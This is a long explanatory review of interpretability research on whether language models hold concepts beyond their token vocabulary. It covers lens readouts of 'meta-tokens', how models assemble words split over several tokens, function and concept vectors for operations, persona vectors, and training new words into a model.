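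Intermediate values in arithmetic don't always respond like this. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied the carries in multi-digit addition in Olmo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model. Probes could decode the carries, but steering along the probes' directions did not change the answers correctly. When Dalton tried to swap carries between 64 matched pairs of problems, a learned swap produced the full predicted answer in 12.5% of cases in the final model and 1.6% in an earlier version, while directly replacing the activations never produced it. The GCD result is therefore stronger evidence than a successful probe alone would have been.

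In this case, the token "gcd" led the researchers to a value that Qwen does use, even though the token may have appeared only because texts about LCMs often mention GCDs. We can't say whether Qwen has a stored concept of "9 as the greatest common divisor" or combines its concept of 9 with one for the role the number plays, because the experiment didn't compare the direction with the one for an ordinary 9.

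The lens may also be less reliable for this sort of task. Nanda reports that Anthropic's poetry and arithmetic results both failed to replicate on Qwen, possibly because of experimenter error or the model's weaker abilities. This is a reason to be cautious about the rhyming verses, which depend on J-lens directions, but it matters less for the GCD swap because that result doesn't depend on them.

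### "Most likely"

The token 大概率 ("most likely") often appeared when Qwen read a question with several possible answers, such as "John ran out of pencils. Where did he go to get more?" Qwen normally replied that there were several logical places and listed them. When the researchers steered against the token, Qwen answered "He went to the stationery store."

Without steering, Qwen committed to a single answer in fewer than 12% of completions on each of the five prompts tested. Steering against the token raised that rate significantly, but random steering did not. The automated grader judged whether Qwen had committed to an answer, so the increase wasn't simply due to the loss of words such as "probably".

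This is still the least surprising case, because a model that is about to hedge may well be about to write something like "most likely". The readout may have reflected the wording of the coming answer, and steering against that wording could have made the reply more definite. But Qwen was writing in English, so the direction must affect more than the use of one Chinese phrase. The same is true of the interpretative meta-tokens, and in both cases the direction seems to represent something that English and Chinese share.

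### Searching the whole vocabulary

Blank, Bhatia and Nanda built an automated search to find more meta-tokens. They gave Qwen 500 to 1,000 samples from each of many datasets, including encyclopedia articles, web text in six languages, trivia questions, maths problems, legal texts, everyday dialogue and coding sessions. They counted a token as firing on a sample if it ranked in the top 20 of the readout at any position and any layer from about 20 to 62.

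This is a generous rule. With 43 layers and 20 places in each, a single position in the text can produce up to 860 entries. Most of these reveal nothing new about the processing, so the researchers used four filters:

- The token had to fire on many samples in a dataset.
- They paid special attention to punctuation, line breaks and the markers that separate turns in a conversation, where many interesting tokens appeared.
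- They removed tokens that a probe could predict from surface features of the text, such as shared words.
- A language model judged how closely the token was related to the text, and they kept those with no surface relation to it.

A language model proposed candidates and guessed what computation each might indicate, and people inspected the survivors. The search turned up "gcd" and "most likely", but most of the frequent candidates were predictable from the text. Only a handful of the others survived, and the researchers said they were fairly disappointed. They listed five further candidates that they had not fully validated:

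| Token | Researchers' translation | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 更新于 | to replace the old with new | requests to fix or replace code |
| 相信在 | to believe in | conversations that resume from a summary |
| 追问 | to press or follow up | repeated or insistent questions |
| 反问 | to ask a question in reply | counter-questions and rhetorical self-checks |
| 引用 | to quote or cite | factual accounts, such as legal cases |

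Some of these could just describe the text. A token for replacing old things with new ones reveals little when it appears on a request to replace some code. The token for counter-questions is more selective, because it doesn't appear on genuine requests for information.

"To believe in" is the strangest of the five. It fires almost only when a prompt begins by explaining that an earlier conversation ran out of space, which has no clear connection with belief. This may be an error in the lens. Alternatively, Qwen may have a concept for resumed conversations that doesn't match any token, and the lens may return the closest one.

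The researchers had also seen "stack" on questions about balancing brackets and "xor" on questions about finding repeated items. Both words name standard programming solutions to those problems, so Qwen may be using the methods or just associating the words with the questions. With the R-lens, the researchers later saw 是什么呢 ("what is this?") as early as layer 6 on a two-step question. The automated search started around layer 20, so it would have missed any token that appeared only in earlier layers.

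In total, the researchers found six tokens for three kinds of processing with some causal evidence. They also found about eight weaker candidates, but had not tested whether Qwen uses anything corresponding to them. The numbers depend on how the lens was fitted, since the five candidates in the table appeared more often in readouts from the official J-lens for the same model.

### Have searches in other models found more?

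The tools for a wider search have been public since the summer of 2026. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the insides of models, had J-lenses for 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families within days of the method's release. Blank's *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matched J-lenses and R-lenses for eight models, including one from the DeepSeek family. But as of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable search for meta-tokens in another model.

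The closest later findings are in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* by Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), who tested a lens for phrases. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B received two versions of an age puzzle, one of which contained a contradiction. It answered "Noor is the youngest" to both, but the lens's readout favoured "contradiction between the statements" for the inconsistent version and "youngest person" for the other.

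In another pair of prompts, the phrase "humour or irony" ranked 3rd when the context made a remark sarcastic and 4,930th when the context made the same remark sincere. On two counting problems with the same answer, Qwen3-14B's readouts distinguished combinations from permutations.

These readouts resemble meta-tokens because they describe how a model has interpreted a text or which method a problem calls for. They also suggest that such concepts aren't limited to Qwen3.6-27B. However, the paper presents them as illustrations and doesn't report how often they occur. Gong and colleagues tested their directions causally on other prompts, such as ones about black holes, but not in these three examples, so we don't know whether Llama uses its representation of the contradiction.

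### What does a small catch show?

The researchers attribute the low yield to the lens's restriction to single tokens. If they are right, we can't infer much from the yield about how many concepts for types of processing have no token.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose we think it equally likely that Qwen has many unnamed concepts for types of processing and that it has few. Unnamed concepts can't appear in the readout under their own names, so we would expect a small catch in either case. Let's say its probability is 90% if there are many unnamed concepts and 98% if there are few. After seeing a small catch, the probability that there are many is:

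(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.48

It has fallen only from 50% to 48%.

This assumes that the number of concepts with single-token names is almost no evidence of how many lack them. We might instead expect the two numbers to rise together. Suppose the search finds 1 in 2,000 of all the processing concepts in the model, named and unnamed. It would then find 5 on average if there are 10,000 concepts, and 0.5 if there are 1,000. If finds are independent and their number follows a Poisson distribution, finding exactly three is about 11 times as likely with 10,000 concepts as with 1,000.

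But if the search finds 1 in 200 concepts, we should expect 50 finds if there are 10,000 concepts and 5 if there are 1,000. Three finds would then be strong evidence for the smaller number. The same three finds can support either conclusion, depending on the search's success rate, which nobody has measured.

Researchers could estimate part of this rate by giving Qwen tasks that require operations with single tokens, such as "translate", "sort" and "compare", and counting how many of those operations the search recovers. The search might miss many of them. Anthropic's experiments showed that Claude could use a word's part of speech without "adjective" appearing in the readout, and an operation that runs automatically might be just as hard to detect.

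The search would also miss rare operations, because it kept only tokens that fired on many samples. If Qwen uses an operation in 1 of every 5,000 texts, a dataset of 1,000 samples will contain it 0.2 times on average.

Nanda writes that the work on its own "isn't strong evidence of many abstract concepts". He already considered many such concepts likely before doing it, and he doesn't treat the low yield as evidence that they are scarce.

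Finding few meta-tokens would be evidence that there aren't many if the search could name phrases and had passed a test on known operations. Blank's collection includes a lens for Qwen3.6-27B with 13,731 words and phrases, including "what this means". The *Oracle Lens*, a modified copy of the same model, generates its own phrases to describe an activation. Researchers could run both on the texts from the original search, provided that the list of phrases covers operations as well as names and places. If the lenses recovered most of the known operations but found only a handful of new ones, it would be hard to argue that Qwen has thousands of concepts for its own processing. It could still have thousands for places, people and situations, which the search for meta-tokens was designed to filter out.

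## Do models form one representation for a word or name split over several tokens?

Language models form single representations for many words and names that span several tokens, usually at the last token. These are the easiest multi-token concepts to look for, because researchers know in advance what they should find.

For example, Meta's Llama-2-7b (2023) has a vocabulary of only about 32,000 tokens and splits "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling", neither of which has anything to do with guards. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives "patrolling" as an example of a word whose meaning a model has to store.

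When "patrolling" is split into "pat" and "rolling", the first token could still be the start of another word, such as "patio". At "rolling", attention heads bring in information from "pat". A feed-forward layer, the block of neurons that processes each position separately, then combines that information with what the vector at "rolling" already holds. After a few layers, this vector should represent patrolling.

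Researchers call this process detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to 2022, when researchers found neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which their model received as the tokens "Libert" and "arian".

### How do the pieces come together?

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took words that are single tokens in Llama-2-7b, split them into pieces, and compared the model's vector at the last piece with its vector for the intact word. "Po" + "or" gave a vector close to the one for "poor" (cosine similarity 0.91), but "err" + "or" matched "error" poorly (0.48).

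Both splits end in "or", so the difference must come from the first piece. When the researchers replaced the attention output at "or" in "err" + "or" with the one from "po" + "or", the vector shifted towards "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, a swap at layer 1 (counting from 0) closed 53% of the gap on average. A similar swap between ordinary phrases, such as "the cat" and "a cat", closed only 6%. In pairs that shared their first piece, swapping the attention output had almost no effect, while swapping the feed-forward output closed 53% of the gap.

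The same two steps appeared in all twelve models tested, which came from eight families. Most of the computation took between one and ten layers, depending on how the model encodes positions.

A model can fail to combine tokens into one representation even for a common word. Llama-2-7b treated "ad" + "vanced" much like "advanced", but after "advance" + "d" it predicted continuations such as "raft", as if the "d" had started a new word. A model may therefore represent a concept but fail to form that representation when the word is split in a particular way.

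### What happens to "pat" and "rolling"?

Busigin and Pinter's method doesn't work for words that have no token of their own, because there is no intact version to compare them with. Feucht and colleagues studied these words by training probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to recover the current token and its neighbours from a single vector. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy on both the current token and the ones before it fell quickly across the layers. It fell much less at other tokens.

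This effect, which they call token erasure, appeared in 5,063 factual statements that Llama-2-7b completed correctly, and in multi-token words from 500 Wikipedia articles. They interpret it as a side effect of the model replacing the pieces with a representation of the whole. But the probes can't show what replaced the pieces, or whether some information about the pieces remains in a form that a linear probe can't read.

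Feucht and colleagues then used erasure to extract a list of words and phrases that the model treats as units. They gave each sequence of *n* tokens a score:

ψ = (δ(last, 0) + Σ ± δ(*t*, *i*)) / (1 + 2*n*)

Here δ(*t*, *i*) is the drop between layers 1 and 9 in the probability that a probe assigns to the correct token. The probe uses the vector at position *t* to predict the token *i* places away. The sum covers the two tokens before each position, adding the drop for tokens in the sequence and subtracting it for tokens outside it. "Calgary", which Llama-2-7b splits into "Cal", "g" and "ary", should therefore score higher than "gary" alone, because the probability assigned to "Cal" from the vector at "g" also drops.

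They divided the Wikipedia articles into the highest-scoring sequences and kept those that occurred more than once. This gave 1,808 sequences for Llama-2-7b and 892 for Llama-3-8b.

These numbers are poor estimates of how many such units the models have. Only 45% of the Llama-2-7b sequences were multi-token words or names. The list includes "North Dakota" and "Mediterranean", but also "enn State" and "0 Women". The method also found only 1.6% of the multi-token words in the articles, and 0.3% when the researchers measured erasure up to layer 13 instead of layer 9.

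Only 5% of the sequences for Llama-3-8b were words or names. Some of the rest, such as "gold medalists", may be real units, but there is no known list of the model's units to check them against.

Erasure may also be stronger in Llama models than in others. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) tried to predict the number of letters in a word from its vector in six models. This information faded quickly in Llama 3 and 3.1, but Aya-expanse and Gemma 2 largely kept it. All six models preserved a distinction related to meaning, between root words such as "progress" and words built from smaller meaningful parts. Word length is a much cruder property than the identity of the earlier tokens. Still, the result suggests that a model can represent a whole word without discarding its form, in which case a search for erasure would miss that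 word.

### Can a model repeat a word from one vector?

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether models recognise multi-token words. They collected 10,000 English words that Llama-2-7b splits into two to four tokens, and made nonsense words by shuffling the pieces. They kept endings such as "ing" at the end so that the nonsense words had a plausible structure. A simple classifier then labelled the vector at each word's last token according to its four nearest neighbours. It distinguished real words from nonsense with 89% accuracy at layer 13, but only 61% when it used the second-to-last token. The model therefore seems to recognise a word mainly once it is complete, which general familiarity with the pieces would not explain.

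To test whether the vector identifies a particular word, the researchers gave the model the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", with the vector from the word's last token in place of X. The model had never received such a vector as input, but it reproduced the word in 64% of cases when the vector came from layers 5 to 7. For 77.4% of the words, it succeeded with the vector from at least one layer.

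The model could also pass this test if the vector still contained "pat" and "rolling" separately and the model read them out. Erasure makes this less likely in Llama-2-7b, because probes become worse at identifying the pieces over roughly the same layers. The failures are harder to interpret, because the model may have no single representation for those words, or it may have one that doesn't work when inserted into the prompt.

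Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the assembled word. They split single-token country names into several tokens and asked Llama-2-7b for each country's capital, which it gave correctly 88% of the time. They then removed the feed-forward outputs that resembled the full country name, in about 5% of layers. Accuracy fell to 41%, compared with 74% when they removed the same number of outputs at random.

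The vectors can replace the original tokens. The researchers added new single tokens for multi-token words, built their entries from these vectors, and briefly trained two small additions to refine them while keeping the original model fixed. Next-token accuracy on Wikipedia text was 51.9%, close to the original model's 52.2%. Accuracy fell to 47.3% when the new entries were averages of the entries for each word's pieces.

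In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) have since applied the repetition test to Qwen3-30B-A3B in fourteen languages. They found that models often assemble a word in stages. For example, "Layla" is split into the tokens "L", "ay" and "la". The model could repeat "Lay" from a vector in the first layer and the full name from one in the fifth. "Lay" is just a step towards the name, so counting everything a model can repeat from one vector would overstate its number of concepts.

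### Does the model look words up?

Kaplan and colleagues describe an inner lexicon, a store of words in the feed-forward layers that the model uses after combining a word's tokens. Busigin and Pinter dispute that it works like a dictionary with discrete entries. When they gradually increased the layer-1 feed-forward output from zero to its normal strength, the split word's similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They argue that a lookup would have produced a threshold or a step.

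This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they scaled the layer's output after the layer had computed it. Even if the layer had looked up a stored vector, scaling the output would only scale that vector, and the similarity could still change smoothly. A better test would gradually change the layer's input from the pieces of one word to those of another and check whether the output jumps.

The disagreement also matters less for counting concepts than for understanding the mechanism. Whether the model has a separate entry for "patrolling" or spreads the knowledge over many neurons, it must have learned what "pat" and "rolling" mean together. It may need to learn less about words whose parts are meaningful. Peng and colleagues added the vectors of two pieces and checked how well the sums matched the vectors of intact words, using the same rotation for every word. The match was better for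 words such as "hotpot" than for roots such as "limit", which they split into "li" and "mit".

### Can other parts of the model copy the whole word?

If the last token carries the whole word, an attention head should be able to copy the word in one step. Language models have induction heads, which copy earlier text one token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words and names.

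They gave models a random string of tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which Llama-2-7b splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They then repeated the string, stopping where the word should come next. They took the output of one head at that point and inserted it into a prompt that did not contain "waxwing". A head that copies one token should make only "w" more likely. If it also makes "ax" more likely after the "w", it is probably carrying the whole word.

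The researchers tested 1,024 names and other subjects of factual statements on Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. All four models had heads with this effect, and the effect was at least three times as large as the largest effect for random tokens. The heads also tended to attend to the last token of the word or name, where we would expect the assembled concept to be. The researchers call these heads concept induction heads.

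Disabling these heads in Llama-2-7b made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at exact copying. Disabling the ordinary induction heads had the opposite effect, and the model could no longer copy nonsense. With 32 of the ordinary heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy exactly. The results were similar in Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b, but less clear in Pythia.

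Concept heads also work across languages. The researchers recorded the outputs of the top 80 heads while Llama-2-7b translated a word from Spanish to Italian, then inserted those outputs while the model translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model often answered with the first word in Chinese. Feucht (2026), in *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, reports a success rate of almost 40%, close to the model's normal accuracy on this translation task.

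This is good evidence that the heads carry meaning that doesn't depend on the language, and that the model uses it. But the evidence isn't specific to multi-token concepts, because the examples are common words such as "child" and "boat", which are probably single tokens in English.

### Athens − Greece + China

Word vectors can also capture relationships between concepts. If the step from a country to its capital is always the same, subtracting Greece from Athens and adding China gives Beijing. This is a well-known result for older word vectors. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested it on Llama-2-7b in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, using the vector at each word's last token. They counted an answer as correct if the nearest vector among the words in the task was the right one.

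The arithmetic worked only moderately well on the raw vectors, possibly because they also contain information about spelling and grammar. The researchers therefore used the concept heads as a filter. Each head has a fixed matrix, *OV*, that determines what it copies from a vector. They added up the matrices of the top 80 heads:

*L* = Σ *OV*

Multiplying every word's vector by *L* before doing the arithmetic raised accuracy from 47% to 80%. A filter made from the ordinary induction heads worked better for changes in a word's form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

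Some relations can't work this way. For opposites, the step from "possible" to "impossible" would have to equal the step back, which is only true of a step of length zero. The method also did badly at matching national parks to their states and people to their occupations. Many of these names are long, so we learn less from the arithmetic about the names that take the most tokens.

The researchers had hoped that *L* would isolate a separate space for meaning within the model's 4,096 dimensions. Keeping only the 256 most important dimensions of *L* neither harmed nor improved the results. In the 2026 talk, Feucht questions whether a true "semantic subspace" exists. The results do suggest that the model doesn't represent each city independently. If the arithmetic were exact, we could calculate the vector for Beijing from three others.

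### How many of these concepts are there?

The repetition test allows a rough estimate of the number. If its 77.4% success rate also applied to the 10,000 words in the nonsense test, Llama-2-7b would have single representations for about 7,700 of them, over four times as many sequences as the erasure method recovered. Those words are only a sample of English words. Including names and other languages could easily bring the total to tens of thousands, although nobody has counted them directly.

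The total would also depend on the model's vocabulary. Llama-3-8b has about four times as many tokens as Llama-2-7b, so more words have their own token.

Models therefore have concepts that are not in their token list, and these are common for words and names. However, people already have standard labels for "patrolling" and "New Zealand", so these examples reveal little about operations or situations that no single word names. Idioms are a little closer to those cases. Feucht and colleagues suggested in 2024 that "break a leg" might also be a single unit, but their main tests covered only words and names.

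## Do models represent operations, situations and ideas that no single word names?

Language models represent some operations, such as finding a word's opposite, as vectors that researchers can copy from one prompt into another. Character traits also have directions that change a model's behavior, but it is less clear that each direction represents a single concept. Ideas that people have no word for are the hardest to study, and the best evidence for them comes from a network that plays chess. In each case, researchers may have found something the network already had, or they may have built something that produces the right behavior.

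### How can researchers copy an operation out of a prompt?

Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model will usually continue with "dirty", although the prompt never mentions opposites. The model has inferred the task from the examples, which is called in-context learning. By the last arrow, it should have some representation of the task, and two groups extracted such a representation in 2023.

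Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, wanted a vector that contained the task but not the answer. They ended a list of examples with a dummy query, such as "Plum", and recorded the residual stream in a middle layer at the arrow after it. They gave the model a new query and an arrow without examples, and replaced the arrow's vector with the recorded one. Across 18 simple tasks, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they reached with examples.

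The vector can override the examples in a prompt. When the examples showed the model how to pick the last item of a list, but the researchers inserted the vector for picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, narrowed the record down to a few attention heads. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task, then shuffled the answers in the examples so that they no longer showed a consistent relation. In these shuffled prompts, they replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts and measured how much this helped:

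effect of a head = *p*(correct answer, head replaced) − *p*(correct answer)

They kept the heads with the largest average effect across tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they used 10 of the 448 heads.

Adding a function vector to a prompt with no examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the largest model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, average accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%, and accuracy on 34 further tasks reached 74.2% with the vectors. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector restores.

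The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. With the antonym vector, GPT-J completed *The word "x" means* with the opposite of x in 55% of cases, up from 1.5% without it. The vector for French translation sometimes made the model translate the whole sentence, although the examples used to create the vector contained only single words.

The antonym vector can turn a word into its opposite and back again because it doesn't contain the answer. A fixed step between word vectors can't do this. The antonym vector works when added in the early or middle layers but has much less effect in late ones, which suggests that it triggers an operation that later layers carry out.

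Todd and colleagues argue that function vectors already exist in the model. This claim is well supported, because the vectors are averages of the model's own activity and the researchers didn't train them to produce any output. However, most of the operations in these experiments already had names, such as "plural" and "translate".

### Can a list of tokens describe an operation?

If we convert these vectors into tokens, some of the tokens describe the task. Hendel and colleagues found "alphabet" and "preceding" among the top tokens for the task of giving the previous letter, and "English" for translating from French. None of these words had appeared in the prompts. In a J-lens readout, they would probably count as meta-tokens.

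Other vectors don't decode into words that describe their operation. The vector for finding a country's capital gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", which are possible answers. The vector for translating into French gave nonsense, even though it worked.

Todd and colleagues tested whether a vector's top tokens account for its effect. They built a new vector that gave the same scores to the original's top 100 tokens. For antonyms, accuracy fell from 48% to 5%. Matching all 50,000 or so tokens raised it to 40%, so much of the useful information was spread over tokens outside the top 100. Capitals were an exception, with the top 100 tokens giving 58% accuracy, compared with 83% for the original vector.

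A search that reads only the top few tokens can therefore miss an operation even when the model has a working vector for it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found the same problem in newer models. Vectors for past tenses, plurals and Spanish translation worked more than 90% of the time, but their top 50 tokens included fragments such as "deo" and "aday". Nadaf computed each vector as the difference between whole activations with and without examples in the prompt, so these vectors may have included more irrelevant material than function vectors do.

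Nadaf also makes the stronger claim that steering can produce answers that are not detectable with the logit lens at any layer. In one Llama model, steering gave the right capital 88% of the time, while the capital was among the lens's top ten tokens in at most 5.6% of cases without steering and 7.8% with it. But a steered answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first five tokens the model wrote, whereas the lens was scored only on whether the answer's first token was a top candidate for the very next token. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own next-token prediction, so the capital should have appeared there whenever the steered model began its reply with it. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from the difference in scoring.

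### Is "antonym" the same concept in every format?

An operation's vector should stay the same when only the wording changes. Nadaf tested this with eight phrasings of each task, such as "The opposite of X is" and "What is the antonym of X?" In Llama-3.1-8B, an antonym vector from one phrasing was as accurate on the other seven phrasings as on its own (both 74%). Most of the other vectors lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy.

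Multiple-choice questions are a harder test for function vectors. In their 2025 study of analogies, Opiełka and colleagues found that the vectors for antonyms and for categories were distinct when the questions were open-ended but clustered together when the questions were multiple-choice. This is presumably because the model also has to represent that it should answer with a letter.

Opiełka and colleagues therefore built "concept vectors" from the three attention heads that best represented the relation itself, regardless of how much those heads affected the answer. To find these heads, they measured how similar each head's outputs were for every pair of prompts. They then calculated the rank correlation between these similarities and whether the two prompts shared a relation, whatever their language or format.

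The best head had a correlation of 0.75 for antonyms, categories and translation, but no head exceeded 0.16 for "previous" and "next". After one example, the concept vectors in the larger model still clustered by format, and they started to cluster by relation only with more examples.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 could still use "previous" and "next" in familiar settings. It was 98% accurate on lists such as the weekdays, and 62% accurate when it had to pick the word or letter before or after a marker. The researchers tested whether it could apply "next" to an unfamiliar order by shuffling the alphabet in puzzles of the form "if abc becomes abd, what does ghi become?" Accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% after a slight shuffle and zero after a thorough one.

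With only 20 prompts per alphabet, these figures are rough. They do fit the idea that the model has learned particular sequences without a general concept of what comes next. But the method is designed to find linear representations, and Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that the model may represent "next" in a form the method can't detect. If the concept is missing, a model can have a token for a word without the abstract concept people associate with it.

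In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extended the comparison to seven relations and four models from the Llama and Qwen families. For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. Function vectors and concept vectors also came from largely different attention heads, with at most four in common among the top 20 for each.

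One example shows the difference clearly. The researchers mixed antonyms with French translations in one prompt and ended it with "salty". The larger Llama model favored the French word "salé" and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. They then added vectors for "antonym" from different sources:

| Source of the vector | Effect of the function vector | Effect of the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
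| English examples | "sweet" up 56 points | "sweet" up 49 points |
| French examples | beginnings of French words, such as "dou" for "doux" | "sweet" up 54 points |
| Multiple-choice examples | an opening bracket up 53 points | "sweet" up 35 points |

The concept vector looks more like a general concept of opposites, but it works poorly unless the prompt contains examples of the relation. In the 2025 study, adding a function vector when the prompt had no examples made the larger Llama model give the antonym 58% of the time, compared with 2% for a concept vector.

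Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the heads behind the concept vector may recognise the relation while those behind the function vector carry it out, or that the concept vector may belong to a backup mechanism that the model rarely uses. The second explanation would weaken the case for calling the vector a concept, since a concept here has to be something the model uses.

The count also depends on whether we count concept vectors or function vectors. Seven relations in two formats would give seven concepts if we counted concept vectors, but up to fourteen if we counted function vectors. The larger number would mostly reflect how many formats the researchers had tried.

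### Which operations can be combined?

Taking the last country in a list and naming its capital is an operation without a one-word name. Todd and colleagues built a vector for it by adding and subtracting three others:

last capital = last item + first capital − first item

With this vector, GPT-J answered correctly 60% of the time, compared with 15% with a function vector extracted directly from examples of the task and 32% when it read ten examples. The model can therefore combine a concept for choosing an item with one for finding a capital, and doesn't need a separate stored concept for the whole operation.

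If all such operations combined this well, two ways of choosing an item and 40 things to do with it would give 80 operations from 42 parts. But the same method reached only 7% on giving the opposite of the last word and 6% on translating that word into French. With ten examples in the prompt, the model reached 25% and 45%, so it must do these tasks in some way that the sum doesn't capture.

Some operations may not fit into a single vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning (2025)* argues that one task vector can't handle tasks that mix a rule with its reverse, such as turning "a" into "A" but "B" into "b". In such a task, Llama-7B gave the right letter when using a task vector, but not reliably the right case, even though task vectors worked well for each direction separately.

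Extraction doesn't succeed in every model either. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models (2025)* reports that function vectors did not work on Gemma 3 models without examples in the prompt. In models where they did work, they were mostly active at particular tokens, such as the colon before an answer, so a researcher who looked at other tokens could conclude that the model had none.

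### Are character traits and emotions single concepts?

A disposition such as flattery affects many kinds of answers without determining what any of them will be. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for traits like this. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)* explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. From this, researchers produce one group of activations that show the trait and another that don't, and subtract the averages:

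*v* = average(*h* with the trait) − average(*h* without it)

Researchers can steer with *v* to strengthen or weaken a trait, such as a tendency to make up facts, or use *v* to monitor how strongly the trait is present. The same method can produce a direction for an emotion, for example by comparing stories about a frightened character with stories about a calm one.

Subtracting averages always gives a direction, whether or not the model has a single concept to match. Suppose that half of a model's flattering answers praise the user and the other half agree with the user's mistakes. Let *p* be the direction for praise and *a* the one for agreement, with both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. If other answers contain neither, the method gives:

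*v* = 0.5*p* + 0.5*a*

The model in this example has no general concept of flattery, even though a probe would detect flattery perfectly and steering with *v* would encourage both praise and agreement. The probe would work because every flattering answer has a reading of 0.5 along *v* and every other answer has zero.

Researchers could test whether a model represents flattery as one concept by extracting a direction only from answers that praise the user, then steering with it. If the model also became more likely to agree with mistakes, praise and agreement would seem to share a concept. If steering produced only praise, "flattery" might be the researchers' name for two separate things. The same test could show whether a direction for fear covers both a character in danger and one worried about an exam.

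We can't tell from steering results alone how many concepts are involved. Nadaf cites work by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all induced the same behavior. It would be absurd to count each vector as a separate concept. Nadaf also cites evidence that a vector that works on average can push many individual answers the wrong way, as we might expect if it averages over several things.

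Traits can also combine, much like the operations of choosing an item and finding a capital. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a study in which researchers extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the standard Big Five personality dimensions, and could do arithmetic with them. A model could then represent someone as "anxious but outgoing" by adding two vectors, without a separate concept for that kind of person.

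Persona vectors are computed from the model's own activations, so they must reflect some differences that were already there. But which differences go into the average depends on the researcher's description of the trait. The vectors are therefore better evidence that a model distinguishes flattering answers from others than that it has a single concept of flattery.

### Can researchers give a model a new word?

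Another approach is to add a word to a model's vocabulary and train that word to stand for something. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues' *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) added an invented word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google. The training data used the word in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" and paired each request with one answer that had the desired property and one that didn't. Training changed only the new word's embedding, the vector that the model receives when it reads the word.

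They trained words for seven simple properties, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. On average, a word closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behavior and the training examples. The word for long answers closed the least, 36%.

The researchers then asked the model what its new words meant. It described wrong answers as incomplete or meaningless and compared them to "a digital shrug", although the training had included no descriptions of the word. To check such descriptions, the researchers replaced the new words in requests with them. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, almost as much as the words themselves.

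Sometimes a word worked much better than its description. One word made the model use "like" very often and closed the whole gap, but the model's description of that word closed only 32% of it. An embedding can therefore cause a behavior that the model can't fully describe.

The model also suggested stranger synonyms, such as "lack" for the word that meant "single-sentence". When the researchers asked the unmodified Gemma for "a lack answer", its average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median reply from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different Google model, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they affect models consistently but their meanings seem unrelated to human readers.

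The effect of "lack" must have existed before the training, since the plain request worked without the invented word. But the effect may be less alien than it looks. A person could guess that "a lack answer" is missing something, and an ungrammatical request might shorten replies whatever word it used. Comparing "lack" with other ill-fitting nouns, as in "a shelf answer", would help separate these explanations.

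People can easily express the idea of a one-sentence answer. "Lack" is an unexpected name for it, so the finding shows that models and people can use words differently, but not that models have an idea that people don't have.

A later experiment in the same study comes closer. The researchers trained a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would be more likely to give, a property that has no ordinary name. The word could control this property, whereas a few examples in the prompt generally could not. But they chose the property and trained the word's embedding to produce it, so we can't conclude that Gemma already had a concept of it.

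### Do definitions work as well as examples?

Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, also trained a new word while keeping the model fixed, but used definitions instead of examples of behavior. They replaced a term with the new token throughout a set of definitions, then trained the token's embedding to help Llama 3.1 8B predict the rest of the text.

One of their terms was "recasting", in which a teacher repeats a learner's sentence in corrected form without pointing out the mistake. When a learner made a mistake, the model recast the sentence 62% of the time if the instructions used the new token, compared with 23% if they didn't ask for corrections. If the instructions used the ordinary word "recasting", the model did so only 17% of the time, because it usually corrected the mistake openly.

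The model was therefore able to recast, but the usual name didn't reliably make it do so. Putting the full definitions in the prompt worked best, with 94% recasts, but the model then often didn't ask the follow-up question the instructions also required.

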